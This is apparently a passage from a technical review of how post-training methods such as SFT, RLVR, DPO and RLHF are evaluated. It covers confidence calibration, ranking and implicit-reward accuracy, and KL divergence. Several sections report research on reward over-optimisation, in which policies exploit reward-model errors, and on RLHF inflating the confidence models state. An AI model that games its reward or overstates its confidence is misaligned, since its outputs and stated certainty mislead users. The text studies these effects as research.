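Li and colleagues compared SFT, RLVR and on-policy distillation on mathematics problems. All three models started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained on the same mixture of problems. The SFT model imitated solutions from a 32-billion-parameter teacher, keeping only those with correct answers. The distilled model wrote its own solutions, and the same teacher supplied target probabilities for every token. The RLVR model trained with GRPO, without a teacher, and received a reward for correct final answers.

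Their confidence score is not a probability of being correct. At each position it averages the negative log-probabilities of the 20 most likely next tokens:

c = −(1/20) Σ_v log π(v | text so far)

If all 20 tokens are equally likely, c is 3.0. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and the others share the rest equally, c is about 7.2. A peaked distribution gives a high score because its unlikely tokens have very negative log probabilities. The scale has no natural link to accuracy, so ECE does not apply. Li and colleagues instead tested whether the score was useful for three decisions.

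Before the model reasoned, the researchers read the score at the first token of its answer and used it to predict whether the model would solve the problem. A problem counted as solved if the most common answer among the model's sampled solutions was correct. After the model reasoned, they averaged the score over each complete solution and compared a vote among all 256 solutions per problem with a vote among the most confident 10%. The results are averages over four benchmarks.

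| Model | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions voting | Accuracy, most confident 10% voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| RLVR | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The ranking of methods depends on whether the evaluator reads confidence before or after reasoning. Before reasoning, on-policy distillation is best and RLVR is worst. After reasoning, confidence substantially helps only the RLVR model, which moves from last to first among the three trained models. Filtering by this confidence lowers the other two models' scores by about five points each.

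The RLVR model's early confidence had an average AUROC of 0.320, well below the 0.5 expected of an uninformative signal, though Li and colleagues describe it as uninformative. The AUROC was below 0.5 on all four benchmarks, so the model's first-token distribution was usually more peaked on problems it would fail. Reversing the confidence score would give an average AUROC of 0.680, higher than that of on-policy distillation. Someone who knew to reverse the score could use it, but a shared rule that treats high confidence as a sign of an easy problem would fail on this model.

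Between these two points, Li and colleagues abandoned a solution whenever its recent average confidence fell below a threshold. Cutting the number of tokens to 30% raised the SFT model's accuracy from 18.8% to 26.9% on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, and the distilled model's from 20.8% to 26.5%. The RLVR model reached 25.1% with half the tokens but fell back to 22.9% at 30%. The SFT model gained the most on AIME 2024, but on MATH500, a larger and easier set, the same cut to 30% added 4.6 points for the SFT model and 6.6 for the distilled model.

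The way confidence changed over the course of a solution helps explain these differences. In the SFT model, correct solutions had higher confidence than wrong ones for most of their length. In the RLVR model, correct and wrong solutions had similar confidence at first and then separated. In the distilled model, correct solutions started with higher confidence, but wrong ones ended with it. Li and colleagues therefore tried measuring confidence only in the part of a solution where it had been informative. Using the last 40% of each solution raised the RLVR model's accuracy to 63.3% when the top 10% of solutions voted. Using the first 60% raised the distilled model's accuracy to 55.0%, still below that of its ordinary vote. They chose these intervals on AIME 2024, which is also one of the four test benchmarks.

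More than half of the RLVR model's 5.4-point gain from filtering comes from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7%. AIME has 30 problems, so the rise is between three and four problems. Li and colleagues repeated the sampling five times, which reduces sampling noise but doesn't add problems or training runs. They also gave two of the three methods a strong teacher. The study is good evidence that confidence behaves differently at different points in these models, but weaker evidence that every SFT or RLVR model follows the same pattern.

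### Confidence stated in words

Asking a model how sure it is avoids some of these difficulties. The answer is on a familiar scale, every model can be asked the same question, and the method works with models whose developers do not disclose token probabilities. Tian and colleagues proposed it for RLHF models in 2023. They estimated each model's probability for its most common answer from ten samples, and compared this with the confidence the model stated. On TriviaQA, using stated confidence reduced ECE from 0.140 to 0.068 for ChatGPT and from 0.078 to 0.024 for GPT-4. Asking ChatGPT for two guesses with a probability for each reduced its ECE further, to 0.050.

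Not every result improved. On science questions, Claude 1's ECE rose from 0.216 to 0.265. Llama-2-70B-Chat's ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.151 to 0.071, but its stated confidence was worse at separating its correct answers from its incorrect ones, a loss that ECE alone would not show.

RLHF can also inflate stated confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 on common-sense questions. Two SFT models spread their ratings over the scale, while related models trained with PPO or DPO mostly gave high ones. To find the cause, the researchers attached random confidence ratings to existing answers and had reward models score them. The reward models consistently scored the same answer higher with a rating of 7 to 10 than with a rating of 0 to 3, even when people had rejected the answer. A policy trained on such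 a reward can therefore raise its score by stating higher confidence.

Leng and colleagues report that PPO worsened calibration, but their figures are mixed. They tested Llama3-8B on six datasets, with and without step-by-step reasoning. ECE was lower after PPO in nine of the 12 cases, and accuracy was higher in all nine. On school mathematics with reasoning, accuracy rose from 54.8% to 73.9% and ECE fell from 0.437 to 0.257. If confidence was too high in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so these figures imply that average confidence rose only slightly, from 98.5% to 99.6%. With Mistral-7B answering directly, PPO raised ECE on five of the six datasets, by at most 0.017.

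The same effect appears in newer reasoning models. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B each stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of sampled answers. They then trained Qwen3-8B with RLVR on mathematics. ECE fell from 34.4% to 31.5% on mathematics, where accuracy rose, and increased from 46.9% to 51.5% on general reasoning, where accuracy fell. By the same arithmetic as before, average confidence rose by two to three points in both cases. An evaluator who tested only one of these domains would therefore have reached a conclusion about RLVR's effect on calibration that the other domain contradicts.

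Stated confidence is a reasonable basis for choosing between finished models, since users can see it and act on it. But it can bias comparisons of training methods, because a reward can change the confidence a model states without changing its ability to answer correctly. Reporting accuracy and AUROC alongside ECE makes such a change easier to detect.

The inflation is not an unavoidable result of reinforcement learning. Wang and colleagues also tested a reward that takes the stated confidence c into account. With z equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, it is

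R = z − (c − z)²

If an answer has a probability p of being correct, the expected penalty is smallest when the stated confidence c equals p, so the reward favours an honest estimate, as Wagner and Abend's proposal requires. Training Qwen3-8B with this reward reduced ECE on mathematics to 14.5%, with accuracy slightly above that of ordinary RLVR. Adding a preliminary round of SFT to teach the model to use the whole range of confidence values reduced ECE further, to 8.6%. Teaching this range was difficult with reinforcement learning alone, because it learns only from the values a model produces, and the untrained model almost never stated a low one. The benefit carried over only partly to general reasoning, where ECE was 31.2% with the new reward alone and 18.2% with the preliminary SFT.

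## Ranking accuracy and DPO's implicit reward

Calibration concerns a model's confidence in a single answer. Preference training uses pairs of answers, so researchers also check whether a trained model ranks each pair correctly. They do this in three ways, and a model can pass one check and fail another.

### Three tests on the same pair

| Test | A pair counts as correct if | What the test scores |
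|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | π_θ(y_w) > π_θ(y_l) | Any language model |
| Explicit reward accuracy | r_φ(y_w) > r_φ(y_l) | A separate reward model |
| Implicit reward accuracy | π_θ(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) > π_θ(y_l)/π_ref(y_l) | A tuned model together with its reference model |

All the quantities depend on the prompt x, which the table leaves out. The implicit reward also contains a logarithm and the factor β, but neither affects which of two answers ranks higher.

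Ranking accuracy depends on which answer is more probable after training, while implicit reward accuracy depends on which answer's probability rose more, or fell less, during training. Explicit reward accuracy evaluates the reward model used in RLHF, not the RLHF policy, so comparing it with a DPO model's implicit reward accuracy compares a training tool with a finished model. Implicit reward accuracy can also be computed for an RLHF policy, because it depends only on the ratio of a tuned model's probabilities to its reference model's.

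An explicit reward model gives a usable score only at the end of the answer. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024), one summary scored 0.65 at its end-of-text marker and around −5 at most earlier positions, so an evaluator who reads the score at the wrong position gets a meaningless number. DPO's implicit reward, by contrast, is a sum over every token of the answer.

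### What a perfectly trained model would score

Let α be the share of raters who prefer y_w. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference in reward between the two answers is log(α/(1−α)). Putting this difference into the formula for the RLHF optimum gives the ratio that Chen and colleagues use to define an ideal model:

π*(y_w)/π*(y_l) = [ π_ref(y_w)/π_ref(y_l) ] · ( α/(1−α) )^(1/β)

Exact DPO, trained on the true shares of raters, reaches the same ratio.

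Suppose the reference model's log-ratio, log π_ref(y_w) − log π_ref(y_l), is −10, so the rejected answer is about 22,000 times as probable as the preferred one. Suppose also that 70% of raters prefer y_w and that β = 0.1. Training to the optimum adds log(0.7/0.3)/0.1 = 8.47 to the log-ratio, raising it to −1.53. The rejected answer is still 4.6 times as probable, so the ideal model fails the ranking test. But its reward margin, the implicit reward of y_w minus that of y_l, is 0.1 × (−1.53 + 10) = +0.85, so it passes the implicit reward test.

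The margin at the optimum is always log(α/(1−α)), whatever the reference model and β. An ideal model therefore has perfect implicit reward accuracy on every pair where a majority prefers y_w. Its ranking accuracy, however, depends on the reference model. If the reference model's log-ratio is −c, the ideal model ranks the pair correctly only when α exceeds σ(βc). In the example, more than 73% of raters would have to prefer y_w. At β = 0.01, 53% would be enough, and at β = 1 the raters would have to be practically unanimous.

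A log-ratio of −10 is easy to reach, because every additional token lowers the probability of an answer. If tokens have an average probability of about 0.6, making an answer 20 tokens longer lowers its log-probability by about 10 nats. Raters often prefer longer answers, which pushes ranking accuracy below 50%. Researchers can correct for length by averaging the log-probability over tokens, but a model generates text from the uncorrected probabilities. Chen and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to sample from the corrected ones, and they report ranking accuracy both with and without the correction.

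### Ranking accuracy in released models

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy for more than a dozen open models, from GPT-2 to 7-billion-parameter chat models, on six preference datasets, using up to 1,000 examples from each. Most scores for the preference-tuned models were below 60%. The table gives length-normalised ranking accuracies for two model families that include both an SFT model and the DPO model made from it.

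| Dataset | Zephyr SFT | Zephyr DPO | Tülu 2 SFT | Tülu 2 DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca Farm (several raters per pair) | 54.5% | 54.3% | 53.2% | 53.4% |
| Anthropic helpfulness, test set | 49.5% | 50.9% | 51.8% | 51.4% |
| Stanford Human Preferences, test set | 43.9% | 42.5% | 44.4% | 45.3% |
| Synthetic Instruct GPT-J | 94.3% | 95.1% | 94.3% | 94.4% |

DPO changed the scores by at most 1.4 points, while the choice of dataset changed them by about 50. Even GPT-2 scored 81.5% on the synthetic dataset. An evaluator who compared SFT with DPO by ranking accuracy would conclude that DPO had done almost nothing, but DPO's objective never required the model to make the preferred answer the more probable one. On UltraFeedback, another of the six datasets, a model scored a point only for putting four answers in exactly the right order. Random guessing would give about 4%, so the low scores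 there are not comparable with the others.

Chen and colleagues estimated the ideal accuracy by applying the formula to Alpaca Farm, where four people had rated each pair, with five values of β from 0.01 to 10. Zephyr's DPO model had a length-normalised ranking accuracy of 54%, compared with a median ideal of 98%. Tülu 2's DPO model and Llama 2 Chat each scored 53%, compared with 97%, and the instruction-tuned Gemma 7B scored 54%, compared with 73%. Chen and colleagues call the difference between actual and ideal accuracy the alignment gap.

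The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The formula describes the probabilities of whole answers, but the 98% comes from applying it to per-token averages. In the earlier example, if both answers are 100 tokens long, the reference model's average log-ratio is −0.1 per token. Adding the full 8.47 to that average gives 8.37, so the pair counts as one that an ideal model ranks correctly. But the true optimum ranks the pair wrongly, because its log-ratio is −1.53 for whole answers, or −0.015 per token.

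The paper's ideal ranking accuracies for whole answers are also hard to explain. At β = 10, even a unanimous vote adds only 0.69 to the log-ratio, yet the lowest ideal for Zephyr is 90%, starting from an SFT model that ranks 41.5% of pairs correctly. Yang and colleagues tested whether the RLHF optimum orders pairs correctly, and their result implies an ideal ranking accuracy of only 54.5% at β = 0.1. This is a rough check, since they used a different model and dataset, but it shows that an ideal model can score that low.

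Chen and colleagues also tracked ranking accuracy during training. They trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B three times each with DPO on Anthropic's preference data, and sorted the training pairs by whether the reference model had ranked them correctly. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs had switched to the right order when the validation loss was lowest. Reward margins widened anyway, mostly on pairs already in the right order. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

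This happens because a pair with a reference log-ratio of −c switches order only when its DPO loss falls to −log σ(βc). Every pair starts with a loss of log 2, or 0.69. In the worked example, the switch occurs at 0.31, but a model that matched the 70% agreement among raters would stop at 0.36, before the order switches. The loss can therefore fall and implicit reward accuracy can rise while ranking accuracy hardly changes.

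### Classifying pairs and writing answers

Ranking accuracy takes little compute to measure, but it does not necessarily predict the quality of a model's own answers. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate diverged when DPO training took Pythia 2.8B far from the reference model. To measure win rate, they had GPT-4, which has the usual biases of such judges, compare the model's answers to 500 training prompts with the reference model's. Win rate began to fall while the loss on test data was still going down.

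Chen and colleagues then varied the reference model's weight in the loss by multiplying its log-ratio by a factor γ between 0 and 2. Ordinary DPO has γ = 1, and γ = 0 removes the reference model. With γ at 1.25 or above, the models stayed closer to their starting point, and ranking accuracy and win rate moved together. They suspect that increasing the margin too much damages writing abilities acquired in pretraining. They tested the relationship between ranking accuracy and win rate on one model and one dataset, so the point at which the two stop moving together may well be different for others.

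A larger experiment compared training on a model's own answers (online) with training on a fixed dataset (offline). Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, used identity preference optimization, the variant of DPO with a squared loss, for both. The experiment had five steps:

1. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model on human comparisons and used its verdicts as the truth from then on.
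2. The golden model relabelled the original answer pairs.
3. Offline training fitted a 770-million-parameter policy directly to these pairs.
4. Online training first fitted a preference model of the same size to the same pairs. The policy then wrote new pairs, the smaller preference model labelled them, and the policy trained on the result.
5. The golden model compared each policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a strong fixed policy.

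All the policies started from SFT models, and the researchers ran the experiment on four tasks: summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and conversations from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. They compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, and the online policies generally had higher win rates. The best online win rates were also higher than the best offline ones on all four tasks, most clearly on summarisation and helpfulness. With both kinds of training, win rates rose and then fell as the divergence grew. The researchers tried several learning rates, penalty strengths and training lengths for the offline runs but only one configuration for the online runs, so better tuning does not explain the online advantage. Online training used more computation, which comparing policies at equal KL divergence does not account for.

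The pair-classification results were the reverse, with offline policies classifying 60–70% of the golden-labelled pairs correctly while online policies stayed at about 50% or slightly below. Tang and colleagues subtract the SFT model's log-ratio before checking the sign, so this is implicit reward accuracy, not ranking accuracy. The offline policies were also trained on the test pairs, so the comparison is a case of objective mismatch. Among the offline policies, classification accuracy had little relation to win rate.

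Online policies did badly on the fixed pairs because their training pairs kept changing. As a policy learns to favour the better of two answers it currently writes, its answers change, and the next pairs come from the new answers. Training moves probability towards better answers without requiring the policy to rank the answers in old pairs correctly. Offline training often separated the answers in a pair by lowering the probability of both, and lowering the rejected answer's more. Preferred answers became less probable in every type of run, and their probability fell most in offline runs.

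Tang and colleagues tested several other explanations for the difference in win rate. When they saved all the pairs from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training, the offline policies improved little on most tasks, so a wider range of answers was not enough. The exception was Chatbot Arena, where the shuffled data brought offline training close to the online result. Training offline on pairs written by a finished online policy also helped little, even though those answers were much better. Pairs in which at least one answer came from the SFT model worked better, presumably because they resembled what the policy was writing when training began. Policies of 3 and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap without closing it. These models are all small by current standards, and the prompts came from the training set, but the result agrees with Swamy et al.'s comparison of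 ordinary and online DPO.

An example with four possible answers shows why neither ranking accuracy nor implicit reward accuracy measures the quality of what a model writes. The preference dataset contains only answers A and B, and raters prefer A.

| Model | A (preferred) | B (rejected) | C (excellent) | D (poor) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 2% | 4% | 47% | 47% |
| Model 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 10% | 88.9% |
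| Model 2 | 1% | 3% | 90% | 6% |

Model 1 passes both tests, since it assigns A a higher probability than B, and the probability of A halved while that of B fell fortyfold. Model 2 fails both, since B is still more probable than A and lost only a quarter of its probability. Yet Model 2 writes an excellent answer 90% of the time, and Model 1 writes a poor one 89% of the time. Real pairs cover far less of the distribution than A and B do here. A single 100-token answer with an average token probability of 0.6 has a probability of about 10^−22, so the ranking of two such answers could reverse without any visible effect on the model's writing.

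Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, produced an extreme case. They trained Pythia-1B to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. Such routes are easy to check but believed to be hard to find in general. Each training pair contained one correct and one incorrect route. The model's implicit reward was higher for the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, slightly above the 98.0% accuracy of an explicit reward model. However, the model could not write a correct route for any network in the training or test data.

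Their proof shows that a model can give every correct answer an implicit reward at least δ above every incorrect one, even if its total probability of answering correctly is at most e^(δ/β) times the reference model's. With δ = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference model answers correctly once in a trillion attempts, the tuned model may answer correctly only about once in 45 million and still classify every pair correctly.

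### Implicit and explicit reward models

Accuracy on pairs matters when a model is used to judge answers. Some developers label new training pairs with a DPO model's implicit reward instead of training a separate reward model, so they need to know which of the two is more accurate on unfamiliar answers.

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained explicit reward models and DPO's implicit ones from the same starting models (Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B) and the same preference data. They trained on one of three datasets at a time, then tested on unseen pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. On unseen pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the runs. On the other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90% of the runs, and the implicit model's accuracy was 3% lower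 on average and at most 7% lower.

Contrary to the average, Gemma 2B trained on Chatbot Arena data scored about one point higher with the implicit reward than with the explicit one on two of the five outside datasets. On RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, the same Arena-trained pair scored 60.1% with the implicit reward and 56.3% with the explicit one. When trained on either of the other two training datasets, the explicit model scored six or seven points higher than the implicit one.

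Lin and colleagues also used both rewards to label training data. Gemma 2B generated eight answers per prompt, and they used each reward to pick the best and worst, then trained the model on those pairs with DPO. After two rounds, its length-controlled win rate against GPT-4 was 13.9% with the explicit reward, the more accurate of the two, and 11.1% with the implicit one, up from 10.1% after ordinary DPO.

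One suggested cause is that the implicit model has a harder task, because it must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The Hamiltonian-cycle result counts against this, since that model recognised correct answers without learning to write any. Swamy et al.'s argument that judging is easier than writing may still explain why RLHF produces better policies than DPO, but it does not explain why the two kinds of reward model differ in accuracy.

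Razin and colleagues identify a different cause: the implicit reward relies more heavily on the particular tokens in an answer. An explicit reward model computes its score from its hidden representation of the whole answer, h, the list of internal activations that encodes the text. If training changes only the final scoring layer, one step on the pair (y_w, y_l) changes the reward of another answer y′ by an amount proportional to

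⟨ h(y′), h(y_w) − h(y_l) ⟩

This inner product is positive when the model represents y′ more like the preferred answer than the rejected one. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so a reward learned from one wording carries over to others.

The implicit reward comes from next-token probabilities, and each token has its own row of weights in the output layer. Suppose training teaches a model to prefer the one-word answer "Yes" to "No", again changing only the last layer. Each step changes only the rows for "Yes" and "No", so the difference in implicit reward between "Sure" and "Nope" stays at zero however long training lasts, and accuracy on that pair stays at chance. In longer answers, accuracy can fall below chance, because making one wording more probable takes probability from others that would fit in the same place, which can lower the reward of a good paraphrase.

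To test this, Razin and colleagues trained four small language models to prefer hand-written replies that agreed with a statement over ones that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original replies perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models still ranked 100% of pairs correctly, but the implicit models ranked about 2% correctly. The researchers then trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on ordinary preference data from UltraFeedback (general chat) and RewardMATH (solutions to mathematics problems).

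| Training data | Test pairs | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Unseen pairs from UltraFeedback | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| RewardMATH | Unseen pairs from RewardMATH | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
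| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better when the subject stayed the same and the wording changed, leading by 47 points on mathematics from another source. When the subject changed, the implicit models did as well or better. "Out of distribution" is therefore too broad a category to predict which reward model will be more accurate.

The two studies also conflict in places. Lin and colleagues' implicit and explicit versions of Gemma 2B were less than three points apart when trained on UltraFeedback and tested on other examples from it, while the average difference in Razin and colleagues' experiment was over ten points. On RewardBench's reasoning questions, Lin and colleagues' UltraFeedback-trained explicit model scored 83.0% and the implicit model 71.7%, whereas Razin and colleagues found that the implicit model did better on mathematics and code after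 training on the same dataset. The models and training settings differed, so the evidence is stronger for the reliance on wording than for the size of the gap, or even for which type of model does better when the subject changes.

A newer benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026), tests whether reward models can match an answer's style to the prompt. Zhou and Li generated four answers to each task, differing in qualities such as formality, length and technical detail, and wrote prompts that each suited one of the four. For instance, a request to define armed robbery in a legal document calls for a different answer from a request to explain it to teenagers. The explicit reward model released with Tülu 3 chose the right answer in 62.7% of pairs, and the implicit reward of Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter DPO model did so in 55.4%. In picking the best of all four answers, where guessing gives 25%,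 they scored 39.3% and 31.1% respectively.

The seven-point difference in pair accuracy is useful to someone choosing between these two models as judges. It is weaker evidence about explicit and implicit rewards in general, because Zhou and Li used both models as released and did not match their training data. The explicit model may have been trained on comparisons that suited the benchmark better. Some explicit reward models also did worse than the DPO model, including one based on Mistral 7B that scored 50.0% on pairs, no better than guessing.

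## KL divergence as a common measure of change

Tang et al. compared online and offline policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. Many researchers compare post-training methods similarly, by plotting a quality score, such as reward or win rate, against the divergence from the reference model. A higher curve means that a method achieves better quality at the same divergence. Rafailov and colleagues used such a plot to test DPO, arguing that slightly more reward is not necessarily an improvement if it comes with a much larger divergence. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, add that a small divergence implies that the model has largely kept its earlier capabilities.

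The methods differ in whether and how they limit KL divergence. RLHF penalises it during training, on answers sampled from the current policy. DPO controls it only through β, which scales the log-ratios of answers in the stored preference pairs, so nothing in the loss limits divergence on other answers. Plain SFT has no term that limits divergence, and the final amount depends on the example answers, the learning rate and the length of training.

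### Estimating the divergence

The quantity on the horizontal axis is usually

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) ], with y sampled from π

Researchers can't sum over every possible answer, so they sample some from the tuned model and average the log-ratios. The estimate is right on average but noisy. In the earlier example with three answers, the RLHF model gives answer A 18% of the time and the reference model 50%. If the only sample is A, the estimate is log(0.18/0.5), or about −1.0, although the true divergence is 0.32 and a divergence can never be negative.

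Many RLHF libraries use a correction by John Schulman, which adds π_ref/π − 1 to each log-ratio. The added term averages zero and makes every corrected log-ratio non-negative. But *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) shows that the corrected estimate can have unbounded variance. The paper proposes computing the exact divergence between the two next-token distributions at each position of a sampled answer and summing the results. This estimate is also right on average, and its variance is never higher than that of the uncorrected log-ratio estimate.

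An answer's KL divergence is a sum over its tokens, so it grows with the answer's length. At 0.01 nats per token, a 100-token answer has a divergence of 1 nat and a 300-token answer has 3 nats. Some studies report the total and others report the average per token, and this choice can change whether a terse model or a wordy one ranks higher.

### Why the direction matters

KL divergence is not symmetric. KL(π ‖ π_ref) averages over the tuned model's answers, while KL(π_ref ‖ π) averages over the reference model's. The table gives both for the three-answer example, where the reference model answers A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and the rewards are 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C.

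| Policy | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF optimum, β = 1 | 18% | 29% | 53% | 1.35 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Another policy with the same reward | 1% | 63% | 36% | 1.35 | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| Always C | 0% | 0% | 100% | 2.00 | 1.61 | infinite |

KL(π_ref ‖ π) rises steeply when a policy stops giving answers that the reference model gives. KL(π ‖ π_ref) is less sensitive to this, but rises steeply when the policy often writes something the reference model almost never would. Work on reward mostly reports KL(π ‖ π_ref), while Shenfeld and colleagues used KL(π_ref ‖ π) to study forgetting, so figures from the two literatures are not interchangeable.

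The training objectives also differ in the direction of their KL divergence between the trained policy π and an ideal policy π*. *Retaining by Doing*, a 2025 paper on forgetting, describes reinforcement learning as minimising KL(π ‖ π*) and SFT as minimising KL(π* ‖ π). *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment* (2024) derives the same direction as SFT for a generalised form of DPO. If a model cannot match π* exactly, the SFT and DPO direction tends to make it cover all of the good answers of π*, while the RLHF direction tends to make it concentrate on some of them.

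### Reinforcement learning against best-of-n sampling

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, compared PPO with best-of-n sampling as ways of using a reward model. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes n answers, and the system keeps the one with the highest reward.

Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements the researchers needed, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of those pairs. They then optimised the proxy's score with PPO and best-of-n sampling, and measured the real gain with the gold model. Nearly all the PPO runs had no KL penalty.

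With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Gao and colleagues call the decline over-optimisation. Writing d for the square root of KL(π ‖ π_ref), they fitted the gold score's gain with

- Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to the KL penalty. Larger proxies and more comparisons improved the gold score. The best-of-n formula, chosen on data up to n = 1,000, also predicted results up to n = 60,000. By these formulas, the gain from best-of-n sampling falls to zero at four times the divergence where it peaks, and the gain from reinforcement learning does so at about 7.4 times. Reinforcement learning needed more divergence than best-of-n sampling to improve the answers, and also more to make them worse again.

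The divergence of best-of-n sampling follows from n alone. Rank all possible answers by reward and let u be the share of the reference model's answers that score no higher than a given one. The best of n samples has density n·u^(n−1) relative to the reference model, and averaging the logarithm of this gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is 0.64 nats for n = 4, 3.17 for n = 64 and 10.0 for n = 60,000. A reward model that gave each answer an arbitrary fixed score would produce the same divergence without improving the answers.

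Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound on the true divergence. It is accurate when the model is unlikely to write the same answer twice in n attempts, as with long answers. If there are only two equally likely answers, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), even at n = 64.

Best-of-n sampling diverges little from the reference model because it can never make an answer more than n times as probable as before. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from the policy that the previous step produced, and without a penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence may be unrelated to reward. For example, the second policy in the table above has the same expected reward as the RLHF optimum but twice the divergence.

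Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is an inadequate measure of how much optimisation has taken place, and they advise against using it to compare that amount between methods. A change unrelated to the reward can increase the divergence without affecting the proxy or gold reward score, while a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially with little divergence.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" also compares best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning at equal proxy reward, the quantity both optimise. The two methods looked much more alike on this scale than on KL divergence, though not identical. Reinforcement learning at first had a larger gap between proxy and gold scores, then peaked at a higher gold score. Adding a KL penalty also widened the gap, so even PPO runs with equal proxy reward could differ in quality. The comparison also requires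 every method to optimise the same reward model, which rules out SFT and DPO.

### The case for comparing at equal divergence

Methods can still be compared by how much reward they gain at the same divergence, even if the amount of optimisation differs. RLHF's objective penalises divergence, so each level of divergence has a highest attainable reward, and the gap between that reward and a method's own measures how well the method solves the problem. In the three-answer example, best-of-2 sampling gives A, B and C 25, 39 and 36% of the time. Its expected reward is 1.11 at a divergence of 0.14 nats, and no policy with that divergence can exceed 1.13.

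*Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical reason for this near-tie. It proves that as answers grow longer, best-of-n sampling with n = e^Δ approaches the reward of the best policy whose KL divergence is at most Δ nats, and the two policies become close. The proof assumes that a model draws each token independently and that the reward is a sum over tokens, and neither holds for real language models. But if best-of-n sampling is nearly optimal in practice too, then PPO's greater divergence is partly a real inefficiency, and a plot against KL divergence is right to show it.

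The theory covers only the reward that the method optimises. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) allow for errors in the reward model and measure success by win rate. They find that best-of-n sampling is optimal if n is well chosen, but that a large n still leads to answers that exploit the errors. Two methods with equal divergence can therefore score the same on the proxy reward but differ in the quality people would see.

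Rafailov and colleagues' test of DPO uses the plot well because DPO and PPO aim at the same objective. In a task with a known reward for positive sentiment, DPO achieved more reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO trained on the true reward. The result shows how efficiently the two algorithms solved one small problem, but it provides little evidence about learned rewards that contain errors.

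### Over-optimisation in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, yet it produces similar curves. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, identity preference optimization and SLiC, each with seven values of β. Win rates, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as KL divergence increased, and runs with a weak KL constraint often peaked after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once. Identity preference optimization kept the divergence lower and deteriorated less.

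Gao et al.'s formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore show that win rates rise and then fall as KL divergence grows, but not that the cause is the same as in RLHF.

The causes probably differ between RLHF and DPO. An RLHF policy finds answers that its reward model overrates. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes DPO's problem as overfitting to a fixed dataset, since DPO never scores new answers during training. An evaluator who compares the two methods at a single divergence may measure one before its peak and the other after it, so comparing the whole curves is more informative.

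### Does the divergence predict forgetting?

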